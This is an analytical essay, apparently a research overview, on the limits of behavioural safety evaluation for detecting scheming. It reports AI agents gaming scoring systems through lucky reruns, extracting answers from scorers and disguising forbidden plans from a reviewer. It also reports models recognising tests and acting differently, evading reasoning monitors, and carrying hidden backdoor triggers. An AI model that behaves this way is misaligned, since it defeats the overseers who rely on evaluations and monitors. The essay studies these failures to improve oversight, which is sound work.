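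## Behaving well in tests and being disposed to behave well

A disposition is what a system would do across situations, including those in which nobody has observed it. A wine glass, for example, is fragile even while it sits untouched in a cupboard. Someone with enough access could find a harm that has gone unnoticed, but a disposition to do harm may not have caused anything yet. Not scheming is a disposition because it concerns what a model would do given a real chance to pursue a hidden objective. Researchers disagree about whether any amount of observed good behaviour can show that a model has this disposition.

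### Two policies with the same score

A model's policy, written *π*, is the probability of each response it could give in each situation. Evaluators test the policy in only a small fraction of the situations the model could meet. If two policies, *π*₁ and *π*₂, are identical in every tested situation but differ in others, any score computed from test behaviour is the same for both, whether it is an average, a worst case or a judge model's grade.

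Sühr and colleagues state this condition for metrics in general. A metric *M* doesn't identify a property *φ* if there are two policies for which

*M*(*π*₁) = *M*(*π*₂) but *φ*(*π*₁) ≠ *φ*(*π*₂)

In other words, the property can change while the score stays the same.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a toy example in which an agent crosses a grid containing deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails mark the safe bridge, but in real use the guardrails are there only half the time. One agent avoids lava everywhere. A second follows the guardrails and fails without them. A third aims to take as few steps as possible, treats plentiful guardrails as a sign of a test, and takes risky shortcuts when they are sparse. All three can pass every test. Another thousand layouts with guardrails wouldn't tell them apart, though a few without guardrails might.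 The second agent is merely brittle, so the problem doesn't require anything like scheming.

### What the theorems assume

Santos-Grueiro turns the argument into a theorem. Its three assumptions are that evaluators observe the model in only finitely many interactions, that the possible policies include some that respond to a signal correlated with being tested, and that two policies agree in every tested interaction but diverge elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test can tell those two policies apart. The proof is short because the probability of any test transcript depends on the model only through its response probabilities, which are the same for both policies in tests.

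The third assumption contains nearly all of the conclusion, so the theorem mainly makes clear what an optimist has to deny. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when its prompt openly signalled a test and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. Someone can therefore produce such a policy on purpose with ordinary training methods, but the experiment doesn't show how often one arises by accident.

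He also proves a more hopeful result. If testing and real use are equally likely, then

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

where *V* is the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any set of actions, and *I* is the information the model's surroundings carry about which of the two it is in. If nothing gives the test away, *I* is zero and the model must behave the same way in both. But the bound is weak unless recognition is almost impossible. Measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information, perfect recognition is about 0.69. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, *I* would have to be 0.00005 or less.

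In a related theorem about averages, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (*The Evaluation Differential*, 2026) compare a policy that always behaves well in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones with a policy that behaves well half the time in both. If an evaluator mixes the two kinds of context equally and reports one average, both policies score 50%. This limit is easier to avoid, because an evaluator with both kinds of context can report the two rates separately.

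Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how much random testing can reveal about a model that behaves badly only on certain trigger inputs. He assumes that evaluators see only outputs, that the safe and unsafe models respond identically to everything else, and that triggers are rarer in testing than in use. If one test input in 1,000 is a trigger, evaluators need 2,996 random tests for a 95% chance of meeting one, which matches the earlier rule of three divided by *n*. With fewer tests, every method of estimating the risk has a minimum expected error on at least one of the two models:

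error ≥ (*δL*/4) × (1 − *ε*)^*m*

Here *ε* is the share of triggers among test inputs, *δ* their share among real inputs, *L* the extra harm per trigger on a scale from 0 to 1, and *m* the number of tests. If half of real inputs are triggers and each causes the maximum harm, the minimum after 1,000 tests is about 4.6 percentage points.

Other theorems rely on cryptography. Srivastava shows that a saboteur with a secret key could set a trigger that no evaluator could find with a feasible amount of computation, provided the evaluator cannot compute the function behind it. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues on similar assumptions that for any efficient method of aligning models without reducing their abilities, someone could construct a model whose hidden flaw survives the method. These results are about what a skilled adversary could build, so they give no reason to expect such a flaw in a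 model nobody has sabotaged.

The broadest claim is in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which applies Rice's theorem from computability theory. The theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. The paper treats an AI system as a Turing-complete program (one that can carry out any computation) and considers its behaviour on all possible inputs. Its argument rules out a procedure that works for every system, but engineers can still prove things about particular systems, as they did for the seL4 microkernel. A developer needs to know how one model will behave during the period in which people use it.

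How much a test can identify also depends on which policies are possible. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026) examines whether a model changes its answers when it should and keeps them when it should. The basic questions alone could not distinguish an ideal policy from any of the six faulty ones it considered. The full set of test conditions distinguished all of them, and two well-chosen conditions were enough to establish whether a policy was ideal. This approach is hard to apply to scheming because nobody can list the possible policies.

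### Why some policies are likelier than others

Taken alone, the identification argument would also rule out measuring accuracy with a random sample of exam questions, which nobody doubts is possible. A model might answer 1,000 sampled questions correctly and fail all the others. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about emeralds. Every green emerald that people have examined also fits the hypothesis that emeralds are "grue", which means green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. People reasonably ignore that hypothesis, though philosophers still argue about why.

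Someone who thinks tests can settle whether a model is disposed to behave well can therefore reply that policies that agree on the tests but differ elsewhere aren't equally probable. In an invented example, a researcher thinks before testing that there is a 70% chance that a model behaves well everywhere, a 25% chance that it misbehaves openly, and a 5% chance that it behaves well only in tests. The model then passes a set of tests that an openly misbehaving model would almost certainly fail.

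| Policy | Before testing | After passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaves well everywhere | 70% | 93.3% |
| Misbehaves openly | 25% | about 0% |
| Behaves well only in tests | 5% | 6.7% |

The tests nearly ruled out one way of being unsafe, but the odds between the other two policies are still 14 to 1. Her confidence that the model isn't faking comes entirely from her reasons for choosing 70% and 5%.

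One reason to infer a disposition to behave well from good behaviour in tests is simplicity. A model that behaves well only in tests needs a way to recognise them and a second way of behaving, while a uniformly good model needs neither. Training history is another reason. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 treats prior expectations as a separate claim from its alignment tests and bases them on experience with earlier models, training incentives and the difficulty of producing a model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. Santos-Grueiro allows for such reasons, because he says his result holds when no inductive biases or constraints fix behaviour outside the tests.

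Random sampling from real use seems to offer the strongest reason to infer from good behaviour in tests that a model is disposed to behave well. If an evaluator draws the tests at random from real use after training has finished, the model can't have been tailored to that sample, so the results would estimate its failure rate in that use, whatever its policy. This works only if the model can't distinguish the tests from real use, because a model that detects a test could behave differently in it.

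### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly recognise tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. The model noticed that the questions were oddly specific, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also detect tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

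Counting such mentions understates how often models recognize tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. Using a tool that translates a model's internal states into words, Anthropic found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems on a coding benchmark and 16% of a test involving destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. These rates come from different tests, so their ratio means little, but Anthropic says that its model Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being tested and does not always put it into words.

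In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried to build tests that models wouldn't recognise. They copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They then summarised tasks from the institute's own Claude Code records and had another model simulate the user and the tools. When shown one real transcript and one simulated one, most models did worse than chance at picking out the test, and the best was right 62% of the time.

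If no model could tell tests from real use with more than 62% accuracy, reasoning similar to Santos-Grueiro's implies that the probability of any action could differ between the two by at most 24 percentage points. That difference would still allow plenty of misbehaviour. A model may also recognise more than it reports when asked.

The tests that mattered most were easier to recognise. In these, the models worked as research assistants at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Every model the researchers asked rated these transcripts as more test-like than real ones. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They accept that a model might sabotage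 research only when highly confident that it would not be caught.

They also separate awareness that comes from an unrealistic environment from awareness that comes from the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind. The second kind may be unavoidable, because a model that has never had the chance to sabotage a frontier laboratory can reasonably suspect that the chance isn't real. This suspicion undermines the test less if people later give the model the same task for real, since it would presumably be just as suspicious then. But a model that suspects a test in a real emergency may cause harm, as Mythos 5 did when it mistook the open internet for a simulation.

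Replaying real work doesn't fully prevent models from detecting a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that models can notice inconsistencies in simulated tool replies even when the conversation is genuine. OpenAI also says that models get better at detecting tests with each generation, so an environment that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next.

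### Raising and lowering awareness

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in ordinary ones. It measures how much suspecting a test changes what a model does, which can't be learned from how often the model suspects one. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and a developer will accept at most 10% in use. If the differential is −20 points, the rate in use is 25%, so the model exceeds the developer's limit even though its test result was below it.

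Some claims hold no matter how much a model's behavior differs between tests and real use. For example, if a model schemes in a test, it can scheme under those conditions.

Several teams have estimated the effect by changing how aware a model is of being tested or watched. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, did this for covert behaviour. They also found that training against scheming reduced such behaviour while making models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from awareness. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of inhibiting that model's internal representations of being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) began a task designed to tempt models into cheating with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fadelli's *AI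 models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study that gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule, and hinted that somebody might or might not be monitoring their answers.

| What the researchers changed | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Suppressed reasoning about being tested (OpenAI and Apollo) | Covert behaviour rose |
| Introduced reasoning about being tested (OpenAI and Apollo) | Covert behaviour fell |
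| Inhibited internal representations of tests in Claude Opus 4.6 | Modest rise in misuse and in cooperation with harmful instructions, little change elsewhere |
| Told Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was a benchmark | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% |
| Told Claude Fable 5.1 the same | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% |
| Hinted at monitoring instead of no monitoring, in ten models | Average gap in rule-following of about 5 to 50 points, depending on the model |

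These results mostly agree, and the first two are the most relevant to scheming because they both raised and lowered awareness of being tested. The others need more caution. Anthropic suggests that thinking "this may be a test" could be how Opus 4.6 spots attempts at misuse, in which case the same thought would protect real users too. thezvi says this shouldn't be hard to check. peralice calls the Fable result, which comes from a single task, very tentative.

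Low cheating rates in league tables may reflect better models, better recognition of tests, or both. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on peralice's whole benchmark, against about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and it seemed to exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan found similarly low rates of cheating, with OpenAI and Anthropic models in the top seven places and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%.

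Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in comparable real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points, and mentioned being tested far more often there. Their success depended on what they thought was being tested. Models that correctly guessed that the aim was to respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they should be resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen say they matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

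Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse than test behaviour. They have to measure the difference for each model and each kind of behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that developers don't do this. Anthropic found that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, but gave little indication of the effect's size or direction. Without that information, evaluators have a reason to distrust the audit but can't use the 43% figure to adjust its result.

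### Reading a model's reasoning

Evidence from inside the model might distinguish two policies that behaviour can't. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another model, can read it and flag signs of bad intent. In the lava example, all three agents take the same safe path in testing, but the third might write that it is staying on the bridge only because the guardrails make it think this is a test.

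Text about a hidden objective is still only a sign of scheming, because a model can scheme without writing about its objective. It may also reach a decision for reasons it doesn't write down. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper calling the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents.

OpenAI's later evidence supports the second adjective. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected and could sometimes escape notice on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such adversarial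 tests, and that it has seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning inside unrelated text.

OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both claims could be true, but the first weakens some of the evidence for the second. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much of the misbehaviour the monitor catches, so a drop in either could halve it. A monitor can detect actions such as deleting files without reading any reasoning, so missed detections are less likely to explain the whole decrease in flags.

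Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were more worried about the precedent Astra set. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can run the same layers repeatedly and so do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

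### Training against a reasoning monitor

A developer whose monitor flags bad reasoning could also penalise that reasoning in training. OpenAI researchers tested this in March 2025. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), they found that models can learn to stop writing about unwanted behaviour while still engaging in it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tasks and a monitor catches 90% of those cases, so it flags 18% of tasks. After training against the monitor, the flag rate falls to 1%. The model may now misbehave in about 1.1% of tasks, with the monitor still catching 90% of cases. Or it may still misbehave in 20% of tasks, with the monitor catching only 5% of cases. The developer can't tell from the flag rate alone which has happened.

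People who oppose training against such monitors conclude that developers should keep at least one as a held-out test and never train on anything close to it. They worry that developers will penalise reasoning for product reasons such as tidiness, and that it will then no longer give evidence of scheming when they need it. They also object to the habit of treating each new training method as harmless until proven otherwise. *A Concrete Roadmap* adds that companies may face legal pressure to ensure that no incriminating reasoning is visible.

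The other side replies that all alignment training uses imperfect stand-ins for good behaviour, including human approval, and has so far produced models that mostly do what people want. On this view, the useful question is which signals to train on. Training on several strong and different signals at once, with targeted corrections, may make good behaviour easier for a model to learn than hidden misbehaviour. A developer who never trains on anything that resembles good reasoning may end up with a model that doesn't reason well in high-stakes situations.

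This reply is a fair defence of training on some signals, but developers still need a signal they don't train on to check that the training worked. How independent of the others that signal has to be is an open question. Researchers could test this by planting flaws in models, training against one detection method, and measuring how far the misbehaviour fell and how much worse the other methods became at finding what was left. If the other methods failed too, holding them out would give little protection.

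### Probing internal states

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers collect these states in cases where they know the answer, for example when a model is lying on instruction, and train the probe to tell those cases from others. Some also change the states directly, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, to test whether a representation affects behaviour, which a correlation alone cannot show.

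Srivastava treats a probe as an instrument with known error rates. If its sensitivity is the share of bad cases that it flags and its specificity is the share of good cases that it passes, the true share of bad cases can be worked out from the share it flags:

true share = (flagged share − (1 − specificity))/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a probe with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of cases, the implied true share is 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5%. But researchers usually learn the error rates from planted flaws. If the probe catches only half of the cases in a model whose flaws nobody planted, the same 8% implies a true share of 6.7%. If it catches only 5%, which equals its false positive rate, the denominator is zero and the flags give no information about the true share. The correction is therefore reliable only if the error rates carry over from planted flaws to unplanned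 ones. Ulurmak and Kurban accordingly want researchers to validate internal indicators before anyone treats them as safety metrics.

A developer could avoid the problem by defining "scheming" as a specified pattern of activity in a specified layer of the network, but this would be like defining refusal by its stock phrases. Measuring the pattern would then be measuring scheming, and two models that behaved alike in every test could still get different scores. But a company deciding whether to give the model control of its servers wants to know whether the model would misuse them. The company couldn't learn this from the pattern alone, because a model could have the pattern and never misuse the servers, or misuse them by some other route.

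## Whether a good enough sign can stand in for a definition

Developers who can't measure a safety property by its definition may still manage with a sign of it, if the sign is reliable enough. Engineers elsewhere do this routinely. People who design neural networks for language judge a design largely by its perplexity, a measure of how well the trained model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words of a passage, then

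perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

A model that gives every word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity is better.

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks points out that perplexity is itself a stand-in for what network designers really want, which is something like an architecture that learns rich representations of its data efficiently. Designers trust perplexity enough that treating it as the goal is mostly harmless. Someone could game it, but in practice this doesn't seem to matter much. Marks calls such areas "numbers-go-up" fields and thinks alignment research suffers from not being one, because newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which research programmes are working, and a few prominent people end up deciding what counts as progress.

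Engineers trust perplexity as a sign of a language model's ability because they have seen for years that lower perplexity goes with better translation, question answering and programming, and they can check this again with each new model. People could come to trust a safety metric in the same way, but only if they can sometimes compare it with the property it signals.

### Auditing games

Marks suggests using success at auditing games as a trusted metric. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a flaw into a model, and an auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is tries to find it. If the auditor is an AI agent, researchers can run the same game many times. They can give the agent a new tool, such as a program that compares a model with an earlier version of itself, and see whether the agent finds the flaw more often. Marks proposes that auditing researchers should work on building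 tools that raise this success rate on a standard set of games.

In an auditing game, researchers plant the flaw, so they know what there is to find and can count what an audit misses. Someone who audits an ordinary model can check whether each reported problem is real, but not whether others went unnoticed.

Ngo, in a comment on the proposal, calls numbers-go-up science an oxymoron because great advances change what scientists think there is to measure, so nobody can score them on the old scale. He argues that if physicists after Galileo had organised their field around raising numbers, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they couldn't have known which numbers mattered. He also thinks a bad metric is worse than none because it leads people astray, and that newcomers to a confusing field ought to be unsure what to work on.

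Marks replies that a real insight should let the people who have it solve a problem that nobody else can. Atomic physicists showed that their insight was real in 1945, by causing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Marks agrees that a bad metric is worse than none. But he says that Ngo's argument counts against setting any concrete problem in advance, with or without a number attached, and that a critic of auditing games should explain what is wrong with them.

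Marks seems right about this. The history of physics gives good reason to doubt that a metric can guide a scientific revolution, but it doesn't show that this metric would mislead anyone. There are, however, specific reasons to worry about auditing games, and Marks gives several.

### Planted flaws and natural flaws

An auditor succeeds in an auditing game by finding the planted flaw, so the success rate over a stated set of games defines the auditor's skill at those games. Developers want to know whether the auditor would find a flaw that arose unintentionally during ordinary training. A tool could raise the success rate in games without helping auditors find such flaws, so the rate is an indicator metric for the skill developers care about.

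The best game available when Marks wrote shows how this could happen. Its model had a hidden goal of doing whatever the reward models used in training rate highly. The model could state this goal but normally did not. The researchers had instilled the goal partly by training the model on documents that more or less describe it, so an auditor who found one would immediately understand most of the goal. According to one commenter, a tool for searching the training data "obviously helps a ton" in this game. A model that accidentally learned to deceive people may have no such document in its training data, which would make the tool much less useful.

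A clean audit is weaker evidence of safety if the audit finds natural flaws less often than planted ones. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden flaw, and the model passes an audit that finds 90% of planted flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds natural flaws equally often, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. If it finds only 30% of natural flaws, the chance falls to 0.07/0.97, or about 7.2%. The developer can't learn from auditing games which figure is right, because the games test the audit only on planted flaws.

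Marks wants researchers to close this gap by testing auditors on natural flaws that people discovered after a model's release. His examples are Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to cheat on coding tasks and the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. These tests would start to build the kind of record that perplexity has. But a list of discovered flaws leaves out the ones nobody noticed, which auditors most need to find. A recent auditing agent's training data may also include descriptions of the famous cases.

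Other commenters worry about models that hide things well. Current models with planted flaws are bad at keeping secrets, so talking to them works better than it might with a more capable system. One commenter would hesitate to call a new model aligned even if auditors had found the planted flaw every time, because an advanced system might exploit whatever they overlook. High-quality games also take a lot of work to build. One of the researchers who built the hidden-goal model estimates that it took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though a second would be quicker.

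### Weak-to-strong supervision

Two studies from Anthropic show what happens when AI agents optimise a safety metric hard. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the first, which is about weak-to-strong supervision. This problem stands in for the future one of people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. A weak model plays the part of the people. It labels training examples, with mistakes, and researchers train a stronger model on the labels in the hope that the student will do better than its teacher. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

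PGR = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

Here *teacher* is the weak model's accuracy, *student* is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and *ceiling* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If *teacher* is 60%, *student* is 75% and *ceiling* is 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75.

The true PGR over a stated population of examples is, by definition, the share of the gap that a method recovers on those examples. It is only a sign of whether the method would help people supervise a superhuman system, because people's mistakes may be quite different from a small language model's.

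Two researchers spent seven days tuning published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on the task of judging which of two chat replies people preferred. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five more days, shared their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. On new tasks, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse.

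In the full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe adapting one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the larger model's knowledge, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the models and datasets they worked with.

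The agents could submit as many solutions as they liked, and they used this in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some trained a model many times with different random seeds and kept the version that happened to score best. Some extracted the correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR went up. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher.

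Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made their test set more like a tuning set. The 0.97 is therefore probably a little too high. The scores on maths and coding are better evidence, although the researchers adjusted the methods' settings for these new tasks.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner worked on problems closer to what people mean by safety. For each of ten failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents knew which benchmarks would score them but never saw the test questions.

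Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or parts of benchmarks. For each one, the researchers computed how much of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score the new model had covered:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

On one hallucination benchmark the untrained model scored 0.577, so a rise to 0.80 would close 0.223/0.423, or about 53% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions:

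overall = (closed₁ × closed₂ × … × closedₙ)^(1/*n*)

A method that closes 90%, 90% and 1% of three gaps has an ordinary average of about 60% but a geometric mean of about 20%. The geometric mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent can't succeed by mastering one test and ignoring the rest.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For each failure, the researchers had also held back a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. They then ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge model then grades the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7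 times larger.

Chen and colleagues tested whether methods with higher benchmark scores also had safer audit scores. For two failures, they audited methods from different places on the agents' leaderboard. The table gives the audit scores for three-turn conversations, where lower is safer.

| Method's rank by benchmark score | Deception | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
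| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Prompt injection means getting a model to obey instructions hidden in the material it is reading. For both prompt injection and deception, methods in the middle of the leaderboard had nearly as much audit gain as those at the top. Four methods for each failure are too few to establish that the benefit levels off, as Chen and colleagues say. A method could also improve its benchmark score slightly and still be worse than no training, as the lowest-ranked deception method was.

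The two signs also differ on the size of the gain on deception. The agents' best method closed more than 80% of the gap on the benchmarks, but the audit score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to a perfect score of 1. The percentages needn't match, because the scales measure different things and the audit is designed to find the worst moment in an adversarial conversation. But a reader who saw only the benchmark result would expect a much more honest model than the audit found.

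#### What the scores left out

The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, as measured by tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Scores for following instructions still fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods passed because the rule could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

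Any one of the ten falls in score could be noise, but all ten together probably aren't. If nothing had changed, ten independent scores would all fall about once in 1,000 tries. The ten experiments used only five models, so some shared a baseline score, which raises the chance to about 1 in 200. Chen and colleagues accurately say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that abilities are unchanged.

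A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, and none was among the methods the researchers reported. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

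Luck also affects honest results, because each winner is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods each had a standard error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which is one reason to prefer the held-out results to the leaderboard's.

### What a second sign adds

An improvement on a benchmark that nobody optimised for is real evidence, because gains on one benchmark don't automatically carry over to others. When Chen and colleagues let a team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It was also tested on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, and it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. They repeated the experiment with three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different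 benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but their average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

When a training method improves results on several benchmarks, a held-out benchmark and an audit, it must have changed something that affects all of them. That may be the property the tests are named after, but it may also be a greater tendency to refuse, a better ability to recognise tests, or a style that judge models score highly.

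Telling these apart requires a second sign that fails in different ways from the first, but some of the held-out benchmarks were closely related to the ones the agents optimised. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out test came from the same benchmark the agents had optimised, with different games for power seeking and a different regulation for privacy. Chen and colleagues also wrote the instructions for each Petri audit to target the same behaviour as the benchmarks, and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both invented the scenarios and graded the results.

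For deception, all three benchmarks that the agents optimised were parts of MASK, and the best method carried over MASK's definition. It trained the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked neutrally, which is almost exactly what MASK scores. This is a sensible way to make a model more honest when its neutral answers are sincere. But if a model gives everyone the same false answer, MASK won't detect it and this training won't correct it.

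The weak-to-strong study gives a clearer warning. For each task, Wen and colleagues built a separate test from different or harder problems, which should have exposed methods that relied on quirks of the original data. On maths and coding, such methods passed the separate tests too, presumably because the new data had the same quirks. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

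None of the tests involved watching the retrained models in real use. Chen and colleagues say their evaluations are "only proxies for deployment misalignment", and that they didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training. They also note that agents can't work on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

A held-out sign also loses its value once someone optimises it. In the main experiments, Petri was the final test, and nobody used its scores to choose methods. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, with the Petri score as the target. After about 60 hours, the best attempt had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The researchers rejected attempts that made the model noticeably better at recognising tests or quicker to refuse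 harmless requests. But the 65% measures success on the target, as the benchmark scores did in the main experiments, and the study has no separate test of the retrained Opus model to compare it with.

### Research that people can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They judge number-go-up research by whether a metric improved, and normal science, such as biology, by whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes predictions that come true. He includes mathematics in normal science because people have strong methods for checking it. People mostly have to judge conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, by thinking about it, and humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way.

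Both Anthropic studies automated research aimed at improving a measurable score. Developers can test whether a Petri score signals how a current model behaves with real users by auditing the model before release and comparing the result with its behavior afterwards. They can't yet do this for a far more capable model that has reasons to hide its aims, because no such model exists, so whether the score will signal anything about one is partly a conceptual question.

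Carlsmith is optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He thinks this would also help with other research, because automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on ways to evaluate AI output and detect scheming. Scheming makes this harder, because people then need higher standards of evaluation and a scheming system might withhold good research it could do.

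Chen and colleagues argue that their setup is comparatively safe to automate. They accept the warning by Bowkis and colleagues that flawed human judgement can let an automated researcher's errors pass, but say that in their study an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works. This is a good answer to the worry that agents will talk people into accepting a bad result. But people still had to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing, and an agent can't correct a mistake in that judgement by raising the score. To make that judgement, the researchers read about 25 test examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark, among other checks.

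### When optimising a stand-in does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when maximising an imperfect metric makes things worse. He starts from a model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). In the model, several features of the world matter, each has a lowest possible value, and increasing any of them uses up limited resources. The proxy, or stand-in metric, depends on only some of these features. Fully maximising the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest value, because any resources still supporting those features could be used to raise the proxy instead.

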